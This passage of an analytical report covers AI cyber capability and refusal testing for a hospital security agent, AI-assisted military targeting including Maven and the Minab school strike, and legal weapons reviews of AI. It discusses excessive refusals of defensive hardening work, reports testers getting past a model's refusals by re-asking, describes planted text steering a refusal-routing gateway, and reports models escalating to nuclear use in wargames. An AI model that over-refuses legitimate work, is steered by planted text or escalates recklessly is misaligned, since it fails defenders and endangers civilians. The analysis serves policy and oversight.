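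On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the best models at cyber work even when it was released, so V4-Pro's true lag on the long attack was probably more than seven months. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

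AISI found little to stop an attacker from using either model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to reverse-engineer software, but the testers got past this by asking again. These results support Talos on any skill that closed models had by early 2026. Restricting such a skill on a commercial model now barely delays an attacker, who can download a roughly equivalent model.

The case is different for newer abilities. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. AISI and its US counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading US models on offensive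 tasks. It also helped with exploits without refusing.

A delay of four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 210 days, is usually long enough to patch a flaw outside healthcare, but it is well short of the 491-day healthcare average that the ARPA-H official gave. Hospitals therefore benefit least from the delay unless they patch faster.

The value of delay also varies with the request. Holding back a tool that writes new exploits may slow some attackers for months, but refusing to help a hospital switch off an unused service slows none of them. Malware analysis falls in between, since an attacker could use it to improve the malware. The argument for delay therefore supports restricting exploit development on the newest models, but does little to justify high refusal rates on hardening. For a hospital that qualifies and applies early, waiting a few days for Defense Access is a small burden.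 Talos's complaint applies most strongly to defenders who don't qualify, or who discover the problem in the middle of an attack.

### Testing a model before buying it

Cisco Talos advises organisations to measure their own refusal rate. A supplier's overall figure can't replace this, because it averages over customers whose work may be nothing like a hospital's. The hospital could do it as follows:

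1. Collect about 100 tasks from past incidents where staff know the right answer. Include malware analysis, hardening and incident response in the staff's original wording, along with some ordinary log searches for comparison, and take out any patient data.
2. Run every task several times through the account, access tier, model version and instructions that the agent will really use. Try it with and without a statement of authorisation.
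3. Count the correct results, the explicit refusals, the answers too vague to use and the requests that a weaker model answered instead.
4. Count silent failures separately by inspecting the test machine. If the agent reports that it switched off a service, check whether the service is still running.
5. Record how many minutes an analyst needs to finish each task that the agent didn't.
6. Give the same tasks to the fallback.

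If the model refuses none of 30 malware tasks, its true refusal rate could still be nearly 10%.

The fallback could be another supplier's model, an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines, or an analyst who is on duty and able to do the work. Talos describes a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends the refused requests to a less restricted model under the organisation's control. This is quick, but an attacker might plant text in a file to provoke a refusal and move the investigation to a weaker model that is easier to fool. The fallback should therefore have no more permissions than the main model, and possibly fewer. The alert should stay open until a model or person has finished the investigation.

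The hospital should repeat the test after every change of model or access terms. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A routine upgrade can also bring refusals back. With OpenAI's earlier models, programs get the highest Daybreak tier available to them by default, but from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards they have to ask for it in each request. An agent that nobody has updated would return to standard refusals on the day of the upgrade, even though its owner's approval hadn't changed.

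## Limiting AI advice in military targeting

Because nobody can undo a strike, the military staff's targeting tool should only make recommendations. This limit protects civilians only if the people who receive them are in a position to reject them.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces choose targets in a cycle. A commander sets the aims. Staff then look for targets that serve those aims, check what each one is, pick a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves or rejects the strike. After a strike, the staff assess the damage and start again.

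The best-known software for this work is the Maven Smart System, a US platform whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. Project Maven began in 2017. Assaad and Dorsey point out in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that it first analysed video, and that operators later adapted it for targeting by experimenting with it. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. An official at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, later said that Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, describes this as the first such US statement about individual strikes.

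CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, explains much of how the platform works. A similar tool would affect the strike on the staff's warehouse at every step:

1. **Merging data.** The software puts drone footage, radar, intercepted messages and existing records on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. If one of them still lists the warehouse as an army depot, the map may show a depot.
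2. **Detecting objects.** Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, such as a truck outside the warehouse. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. **Ranking targets.** The software puts the candidates in order. In Maven, Anthropic's model Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).
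4. **Matching weapons.** The software compares nearby aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and proposes the best options.
5. **Estimating civilian harm.** Software can count the people visible in an image and mark known schools and hospitals, but it can't see the families asleep above the warehouse. Staff must also judge whether the expected harm would be excessive for the military gain. Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build safeguards for this judgement into such systems, and that doing so may not be technically possible.
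6. **Deciding and striking.** The commander approves the strike, and a user can send the order from the same screen.
7. **Assessing the result.** New footage shows whether the building is still standing. It may not show who was inside.

An error at the first step can carry through all the later ones. If a warehouse is wrongly recorded as a military depot, the truck outside looks like a military truck, the building moves up the ranking, and the estimate of civilian harm is based on the assumption that the building is empty.

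### How a ranking can settle the outcome

Suppose the tool returns a ranked list of 240 possible targets and four officers have eight hours to check them. At 20 minutes each, they get through 96. They naturally start at the top, so nobody looks at the other 144. The commander formally chooses every target, but only from the 96 that the software ranked highest.

The ranking of targets depends on what the software measures. A warehouse might rank high because the phones of suspected fighters often appear there at night, even though the phones belong to men who live upstairs. An officer who sees only "rank 1, confidence 94%" cannot know this.

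When an AI recommendation arrives with a weapon already chosen and a legal justification already drafted, the officer has to make the case against the strike rather than for it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists framing effects, automation bias and action bias (a preference for acting over waiting) among the known problems with decision-support systems. A list of targets encourages action bias because it doesn't include the option of waiting.

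The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true even when software largely determines the outcome.

### Evidence that the tools help

The US Army used Maven in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares the efficiency of a cell in an exercise with that of one in a real war. It doesn't show whether the smaller cell would have struck the wrong building more or less often.

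Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since the exercises but gives no newer accuracy figure.

A tool that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful, because it can process images that no analyst would have time to review. One commercial satellite company told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to review a day of its imagery. But someone has to check the tool's results. If 60% of 1,000 labels are correct, 400 are wrong, and even reviewers who catch 84% of the errors would miss 64.

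Most of the other figures are claims or measures of activity. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. CSIS also repeats an unnamed official's claim that language models make targeting another five times faster. Neither figure comes with a published method.

Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next during the war, in which US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use had produced. Heavy use shows that staff wanted the tool or were ordered to use it, but not that it improved their decisions.

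In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would give commanders "faster access to better information" and keep human judgement at the centre of targeting, according to NDTV. Stanley was describing what the Pentagon hopes to build, and there are no results yet.

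*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It describes how these systems can help commanders understand a situation and act sooner, but only if the military defines what each system is for and trains its users to recognise biased data and their own over-reliance. The study offers guidance and does not test any system, so it does not measure how large the benefit is.

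### Israel's target-generation systems

The most serious allegations about AI targeting concern the war in Gaza. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in 2024 that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to list tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, often checking only that the target was male, although they knew the system made mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the case as an example of people deferring to a machine.

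The Israeli military disputed the account. It said that it didn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently.

The allegations rest on interviews with unnamed officers, and outsiders have no review records to test either version. If the officers are right, one reviewer could approve 180 people an hour as targets and would catch hardly any mistakes. Even then, the software would only partly explain civilian deaths, because commanders also decide how many to accept and which bombs to use.

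Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and the Gospel, two Israeli systems for generating targets, could in principle pass a formal legal review, because the problem is less their design than how the military uses them. Restricting only the software would therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed.

### The Iran war and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, but other counts are higher. The school was next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base.

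AI's role in the strike was still unresolved on 23 October, and the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials have confirmed that US forces used Maven throughout the campaign. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say Maven included the site among its recommended targets and that some staff trusted it too much, but Bloomberg didn't report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

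Reporters have described the data failure in more detail, though again mostly from unnamed officials. The school had once been part of the military compound, and a wall had separated the two by 2016. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The main database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

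According to CNN's sources, cited in SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the targeting system carried warnings about outdated records, and commanders approved some targets with such warnings anyway to save time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one.

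If this account is right, a more accurate model would not have saved the school, because people overrode a warning. Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* and recalls earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and another killed ten civilians in 2021.

But human error doesn't entirely rule out the tool as a cause. Faster target production gives staff more records to recheck, and the rechecking didn't keep up. It also leads to more mistakes unless the error rate falls by the same factor. A staff that strikes 100 targets with a 1% error rate hits one wrong building. If software halves the error rate but lets the staff strike 1,000 targets, the staff hits five wrong buildings.

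Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the military's official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), so an old error can reappear in a later target list.

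### Wargames with language models

Commanders can also ask a language model what to do next, and some of its advice concerns far more than one building. During the Iran strikes, Central Command reportedly used Claude for "simulating battle scenarios" as well as for identifying targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

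*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, choosing each turn from a scale of actions from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

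These results are weak evidence of how often a real staff would escalate. The models played leaders, whereas a staff's model would advise people who can ignore it and whose families are within range of the missiles. The games had no human players, so they don't show whether people would have done better in the same scenario. A model may also act differently in a game than it would in a real crisis.

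The deadline's effect is the most useful finding for a military staff, because real requests for advice often come with deadlines. Officers could give their own tool the same crisis with and without a deadline and compare its recommendations. If the recommendations change, the staff has a good reason not to let the tool rank options during an emergency.

### Comparing the limits

A military can restrict advice in several ways without giving up the software altogether.

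| Limit | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No target nomination: software organises data but proposes no targets | Attacks that begin with a false match | Coverage, because nobody watches much of the footage |
| Advice without ranking | Software choosing which targets get attention | Staff time to sort the list, and urgent targets may wait |
| Mandatory second source | Strikes based on one outdated or false record | Minutes for a web search, but hours or days for new surveillance |
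| Minimum review time | Approvals after a 20-second glance | Moving targets may escape |
| Cap on targets per reviewer | Fatigue and careless checks | More staff or fewer strikes |
| No use in some areas, such as dense cities | Errors where they would kill most people | Slower work where the enemy may be hardest to find |

Requiring a second source looks like the safeguard that offers the most protection for the effort. The school in Minab had its own website and social media accounts, so a few minutes of searching might have saved it. But the second source has to be independent. A map, a target list and a legal justification count as one source if they all draw on the same old database.

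Other limits would have done less. A ban on AI target nomination wouldn't have removed the school from the database, because people had put it there. A minimum review time helps only if the reviewer can check something other than the faulty record.

Removing the ranking can also backfire. Officers who have time to check only 96 of 240 targets may then take the first 96 on the page. It would be better for the commander to choose the ranking criteria, for example by putting active missile launchers first, and for the software to show why it ranked each target where it did.

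Spending 30 minutes reviewing each target would require relatively few people. A reviewer could check 16 targets in an eight-hour shift. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, which would have required some 22 reviewers per day, and the first day's 1,000 targets would have required 63. If staff reject one candidate for every one they approve, those numbers double. This would reverse some of the staff reductions from Scarlet Dragon, but the total would still be a small fraction of the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell. Finding enough qualified reviewers may be harder than paying for them, and half an hour won't be enough when only a new drone flight can provide good evidence.

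The limits should also differ by type of target. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, so a mandatory half-hour delay could lead to deaths, but a building will usually still be there the next day. The 13,000 targets in Iran included 1,450 connected with industry, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and many of those must have been factories that couldn't move. In the earlier decision rule, d, the damage done by each minute of delay, is close to zero for most of them. If CNN's sources are right, the military did nearly the reverse in Iran, checking the mobile targets but not the fixed ones.

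Some sites do need to be struck early in a war. An enemy may empty a headquarters once the first bombs fall, and aircrews are in danger until someone destroys the fixed radars that guide missiles towards them. But a military usually plans its opening strikes in advance, so it has time to check those sites before the war starts.

### Tempo and binding limits

The military case for speed is that the side that finds and strikes first destroys enemy weapons before they can fire. An army that spends half an hour checking each target may lose to one that doesn't. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine makes this argument and cites adversaries' progress in AI.

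Supporters also argue that AI can protect civilians. Stanley says that people and machines each make mistakes and that a team of both can catch more of them. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and flag a possible school for a person to examine. This is a good argument for using AI to challenge targets but not for using it to produce more of them, and a military could easily use AI only to challenge them.

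Striking targets faster may not win the war, either. Defense One (2026) argues that the use of Maven puts tactics ahead of strategy, and that nothing connects the targets forces strike to the war's aims. A military staff can know that 13,000 targets were struck in 38 days and still not know whether the enemy is closer to giving up.

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, lasting until states ensure, among other things, that the systems are predictable and explainable and run at a speed people can follow. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on urgency. Human Rights Watch's best argument is that a military can't create the urgency itself, by adopting a faster method, and then use it as an excuse for skipping the checks. This fits what reporters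 have described in Minab, where no enemy action forced the staff to strike a fixed site on the first day.

The campaign group Article 36 also wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules. Writing for the group in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) argue that people should have a right to keep their personal data out of AI targeting systems. They reject the claim that AI will protect civilians because so far they see more attacks and very little human evaluation.

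A moratorium would prevent the worst uses, but it would do nothing about outdated databases and could stop a military from using software that spots them. Its boundary is also unclear, because a model that draws a box around a truck isn't obviously the "basis" of a decision, yet it may determine which truck an officer looks at. The states that rely most on these tools are unlikely to agree to a moratorium.

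Requiring a second source and a minimum review time for fixed targets would be a smaller demand on those states, and investigators could check whether staff had complied. The software can record which evidence an officer opened and for how long. Investigators would then not have to rely on an unnamed officer's memory to learn, for example, that a review lasted 20 seconds and covered one old database entry.

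## Deciding whether a system needs a weapons review

A state could let its staff use a targeting tool only if they find a second source for every fixed target. It could set this condition in a weapons review, the legal check that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The treaty does not define those words, and lawyers disagree about whether they include software that only gives advice.

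### What Article 36 requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to conduct a review whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, in peacetime as well as in war. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts more than 170 parties to the treaty. He also cites a 2019 article reporting that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the real number may be higher.

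Reviewers have to decide whether using an item would break international law "in some or all circumstances". They first check whether Article 36 covers the item, then look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts it. If they find none, they test the item against general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They consider how forces would normally use the item, not every way someone might misuse it. They apply human rights and environmental law as well as the laws of war, but don't consider cost or ethics.

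Reviewers can also approve an item with conditions. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon that forces may use against empty vehicles and structures but not against people.

The treaty doesn't prescribe a review procedure. A committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser can carry out the review if they have enough expertise. But a state that buys a weapon can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another government's review. A treaty party that bought a targeting tool from an American company would have to examine it for itself, even if the Pentagon already used it.

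### The dispute over states outside the treaty

The United States and Israel haven't joined Additional Protocol I. They would still have to carry out reviews if Article 36 were part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it.

There is only weak evidence that customary law requires states to review weapons. Supporters of that view can cite the treaty's wide membership and an earlier duty to review weapons in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But most members don't seem to carry out reviews, so membership is poor evidence of what states do. The conduct of non-members therefore matters a great deal, and Buchan knows of only two that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel. The United States does so as a matter of policy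 and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel praises reviews as the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but doesn't call them a customary duty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) derives a duty to review weapons from a different source, Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the laws of war. Buchan partly agrees. He thinks Article 1 requires a check before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not during research or development, and only against the laws of war.

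The United States already reviews weapons, so the dispute there is mostly about what it has to review. According to Buchan, American reviews cover "weapons or weapons systems" but not means and methods of warfare more generally. A targeting tool that a treaty party had to review as a means of warfare could therefore go unreviewed in the United States, which runs Maven.

### Whether decision support counts

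On a narrow reading, a review covers only what causes harm. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and lawyers widely accept that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out such attacks. A 1979 US Army regulation that Buchan quotes also counted the parts a weapon needs to operate, but only those with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A ranked list of targets injures nobody until someone acts on it. The narrow reading sets a fairly clear boundary and spares the military from reviewing every map and weather forecast.

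A functional reading covers software that is integral to an attack, even if another part of the system does the damage. The Netherlands and Switzerland argued in 2017 that anyone reviewing a missile system must consider a targeting sensor installed as a critical part of it. Buchan applies the same idea to Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system, which identifies an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land, decides whether to engage it and steers the interceptor. He treats these functions as one weapon system because they form a continuous sequence from identification to interception.

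In the military staff's case, officers and a commander do break the chain, so Buchan relies on the word "means". Lawyers used to treat "means" and "weapons" as much the same thing, but now typically define a means of warfare as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force using it. Buchan places Lavender and the Gospel in this category, along with Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes. All three help staff find people or buildings to attack, and he doesn't think it matters that a person makes the final decision.

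He excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. This boundary is hard to apply because he also endorses a test under which a surveillance system needs review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. A terrain map that shows officers which road leads to the warehouse could meet that test.

A chapter in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* offers a more selective test. Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, studied how states describe weapons, means and methods of warfare, and drew four criteria from their practice:

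- The item poses a challenge to the application of international humanitarian law, another name for the laws of war.
- It is integral to military decision-making.
- It has a significant impact on military operations.
- It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

An item that meets all four criteria shouldn't enter use until someone has carefully examined whether it is lawful. Requiring all four exempts a lot of ordinary software. For instance, a program that plans fuel deliveries may have a significant impact on operations, but it rarely makes it harder to tell civilians from combatants. However, words like "significant" and "critical" are open to interpretation, so a military that wanted to avoid a review could probably argue that its system doesn't meet all four criteria.

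Blanchard and Bruun, in their comparison for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, are more cautious than Buchan. They consider autonomous weapons clearly subject to review but are less sure about decision support, because it informs a person's legal judgement rather than carrying out an attack. They find components such as critical software especially uncertain. They report the ICRC's view that decision support built into a weapon platform is a means of warfare, while decision support that influences how forces use weapons is a method. They add that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically.

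A product's description is an unreliable basis for deciding whether it needs a weapons review. If officers passively approve whatever a decision-support tool recommends, it is effectively an autonomous weapon. Some experimental programmes also connect decision support to fire-control systems, so that the AI can cue a weapon automatically. A tool that was only advisory when the military bought it may therefore not remain so.

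The functional reading is more convincing. The treaty lists "means" separately from "weapons", and the narrow reading makes the extra word largely redundant. The wording doesn't settle the matter, because lawyers once used the two terms almost interchangeably. But a tool that proposes a school as a target can contribute to the same deaths as a faulty missile sensor, and a reviewer who looks only at the missile would miss the fault in the tool.

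### When code counts as a weapon

Malware that makes a turbine tear itself apart is fairly easy to classify as a weapon because it causes physical damage. States disagree about code that only stops a computer from working or changes its data. Buchan reports that some treat these effects as an attack, citing position papers from countries including Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand. Software designed to cause them can be a weapon under that approach, but not under one that requires physical damage.

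Code that is not a weapon may still be a means of warfare if it feeds information into targeting. An intruder's program does this when it secretly copies radar positions for a bombing plan, but not when it is used to read a diplomat's email. A way of using code can also be a method of warfare. Buchan gives the example of a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic until it stops responding.

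The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, examines how international law applies to cyber operations. Most of its experts concluded that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command can replace a formal review. This suits operations in which staff adapt a tool at short notice. Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers will always know enough to assess complex AI, or be able to reach the engineers who do.

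American guidance is less clear. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that policy requires legal review of newly acquired weapons and weapon systems, but that requirement does not settle whether a given piece of code is a weapon. The 1979 Army regulation defined weapons to include devices intended to disable or destroy enemy equipment. That definition could cover code that shuts down a server, but it is too old to be a good guide to how the Army would classify such code now.

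An agent that only defends its owner's network usually falls outside Article 36. It acts on machines the owner controls, so it does no violence to an adversary and adds little to anyone's ability to attack. A defensive purpose doesn't exempt a system, however, because the treaty's definition of attacks includes violence in defence. Buchan gives the example of software that protects a state's own networks and is later modified to pursue intruders into their networks. The modified software needs a review, even if its owner's purpose is still to stop attacks.

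### The three examples

| Test | Hospital alert agent | Targeting tool | Military cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading: only what causes harm | Outside | Outside, unless it directly controls a weapon | Disputed, because the relay stops but nothing breaks |
| Functional reading, including means of warfare | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Klonowska's four criteria | Fails at least the last one | Probably meets all four | Probably meets all four |
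| US policy: weapons and weapon systems | Outside | Probably outside if it stands alone | Covered if disabling equipment counts |

The hospital's agent clearly doesn't need a weapons review, because a civilian hospital isn't acquiring anything for warfare and the agent's most drastic action is to disconnect the hospital's own machines. An army hospital could also use the agent without a weapons review. The agent's developers would still need to test it for safety, because it could harm patients even though it isn't a weapon.

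The readings differ most over the targeting tool. Reviewers who use the narrow reading would examine the bomb that hits the warehouse but not the software that put the warehouse at the top of the list. Reviewers who use Klonowska's criteria would probably examine the software too, because it affects how officers distinguish civilians from fighters, the staff builds its decisions around it, and it increases the number of targets the force can attack.

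The disagreement over the cyber agent is about lost function, because its commander wants the relay offline for two hours and then working again. States that count a loss of function as an attack would call the agent a weapon. A state that looks only for physical damage might not, but it could still review the agent as a means of warfare if bombers are waiting to fly through the gap in radar coverage. If the commander wants the gap only so that a medical helicopter can collect wounded soldiers, the agent's contribution to offensive capability is much less obvious.

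If the staff reviewed only the shutdown command, they would leave out most of what the agent does, including mapping the network and any break-in to a civilian machine on the way.

### A general model that gains tools

Suppose a military staff buys a general language model to summarise emails. No one could plausibly call that model a weapon. Later, an officer connects it to drone footage and asks it to propose targets. A colleague then links it to the software that sends strike orders to aircraft. The model has not changed, but it is now part of a system for carrying out attacks.

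Buchan discusses a similar case, in which a state develops surveillance software for the police and later decides it would be useful in war. He argues that the state must review the software as soon as it identifies the military use. By the same logic, the staff should review the model when an officer first decides to use it for targeting, before anyone connects it to aircraft.

A weapons review has to cover the model together with the data it receives, the tools it can operate, the instructions it follows and the people who check its answers, because the result depends on all of these. It would make little sense to treat every general model as a weapon just because someone could use it for targeting. Reviewers are supposed to judge normal use, and almost any computer could help someone plan an attack.

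A review may become due without anyone noticing. A purchase produces a contract that a lawyer can see, but an officer can connect a new tool in an afternoon. Reviewers could easily miss a change like Maven's move into targeting, which happened through operators' experiments. A military could deal with this by requiring administrators to notify the reviewers before approving any request to connect a model to a target database, a weapon or an enemy network.

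The staff also can't pass the review on to the supplier. Buchan expects reviewers to need help from the companies that build these systems, since few lawyers can assess a language model on their own. A supplier may be reluctant to disclose how it trained the model, and without that information reviewers may have to rely more on their own tests. If the supplier's government studies the product before licensing its export, that study may trigger a weapons review there too, although export classification follows separate rules.

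### Reviewing a system that keeps changing

Unlike a rifle, an AI system that passes a weapons review may behave differently a year later, even if the military does not change it, because the supplier can replace the model and the enemy can change the system's inputs. Reviewers therefore need evidence about how the system behaves, limits on where staff may use it, and a clear rule for when to review it again.

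Good test results aren't always enough. Buchan points out that developers often can't explain why a model succeeds, so its results may owe more to luck than to sound judgement. Gaps in its training data may appear only when it is used in unfamiliar places, and a system that learns during use may start to behave differently from the version reviewers tested. Enemies can also cause errors, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

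To be 95% confident that a targeting tool mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 schools for military buildings, testers would need to see it classify about 300 schools without making that error. The schools would also have to resemble those in the country where the military plans to use the tool. A tool that correctly identifies 300 large brick schools with painted playgrounds could still mistake a two-room school beside a naval base for a military building.

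If reviewers still have doubts after the tests, they can restrict the system to defence, to predictable environments or to use under direct human control. If none of these restrictions would work, they can refuse to approve it. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that identifies people accurately at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Its reviewers could give commanders a checklist of acceptable conditions for using it. For Maven, reviewers could similarly forbid staff from relying on its labels in poor visibility unless the staff had other evidence.

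Buchan also wants the review of Where's Daddy? to warn commanders that striking people at home creates a risk of excessive civilian harm. Commanders would have to estimate that harm carefully and consider waiting or using a smaller weapon. This advice is useful, but they can ignore it, as some reportedly ignored the warnings about old records in Iran. Software could enforce a few conditions more reliably, for example by blocking strike orders against a fixed site until an officer attached a recent check from an independent source.

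States disagree about when an existing system counts as "new" again and needs another review. Buchan argues for a fresh review after a "material change", such as giving defensive software the ability to attack, but not after making a drone lighter to save fuel. He rejects continuous review, whereas Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives. The UK's policy calls for a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

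A language model makes the "material change" test hard to apply, because a minor-looking update can alter its answers in ways that nobody expected. The UK's wording avoids that problem, but read literally it could require a new legal review every few weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun the tests after every update, with some new cases added, and send the system back to the lawyers only if one of the following happens:

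- It starts to act where it previously only recommended, even if someone has merely changed a setting.
- It gains a tool, data source or network connection that affects whom or what it could harm.
- Its test results change enough to undermine the original approval.
- Staff want to use it in conditions that the tests didn't cover.
- The state accepts a new legal obligation that applies to it.

The first of these would include a change like switching Patriot from manual to automatic mode, unless the original review had covered both modes.

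A further problem is that the military cyber agent might write new attack code during a mission. If each program counts as a new weapon, the agent could need several reviews in an hour. A legal adviser beside the commander could answer quickly, as the *Tallinn Manual* envisages, but would struggle to assess unfamiliar code in a few minutes. Approving the agent in advance for a narrow set of effects would be more practical. The reviewers might let it shut down a named type of relay, provided a restart would restore it, and forbid code that spreads by itself. Anything outside those limits would have to wait for another review.

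### The counter-drone memo and the cost of delay

The strongest objection to wider reviews is that they delay equipment troops need. In a memo dated 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to speed up approvals for systems that detect or stop drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials must treat delays in approving these systems as operational risks.

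The memo sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, starting only when reviewers have the information they need. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* qualifies the limit with "generally", so it isn't absolute. ExecutiveGov reports that systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review.

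The memo shows that the Pentagon's leadership regards legal review as one cause of delay. Hegseth also targeted radio-frequency permissions, weapons safety reviews and the approvals a system needs before it can run on military networks. The published accounts give an earlier duration only for the network approvals, which took "months", so legal review may have been a small part of the problem.

Ten days could be enough for a lawyer to assess a familiar jammer with a complete test report. For an AI system, producing the report is likely to take longer than reading it, and that time doesn't count towards the 10 days. A military that wants faster reviews of targeting software would gain more from preparing its tests early than from hurrying its lawyers. Sharing evidence would also help. The memo directs the armed services to share completed legal reviews, and not to repeat a safety review of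 the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

The lighter treatment of sensors is sensible for a microphone that warns guards about a drone. It is riskier if the sensor's software decides which objects are hostile and passes them to an interceptor. In the Dutch and Swiss view, such a sensor is a critical part of the weapon, and reviewers need to examine it. Basing the exemption on what a sensor connects to would be safer than relying on the manufacturer's label.

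The memo also makes it harder for officials to refuse a request than to approve one. Anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of the programme, but the published summaries mention no such duty for approvals. As with the hospital's approver, this encourages officials to agree. Drone attacks on bases are a real danger, but approving a system in a hurry is also dangerous if that system mistakes a small aircraft for a drone.

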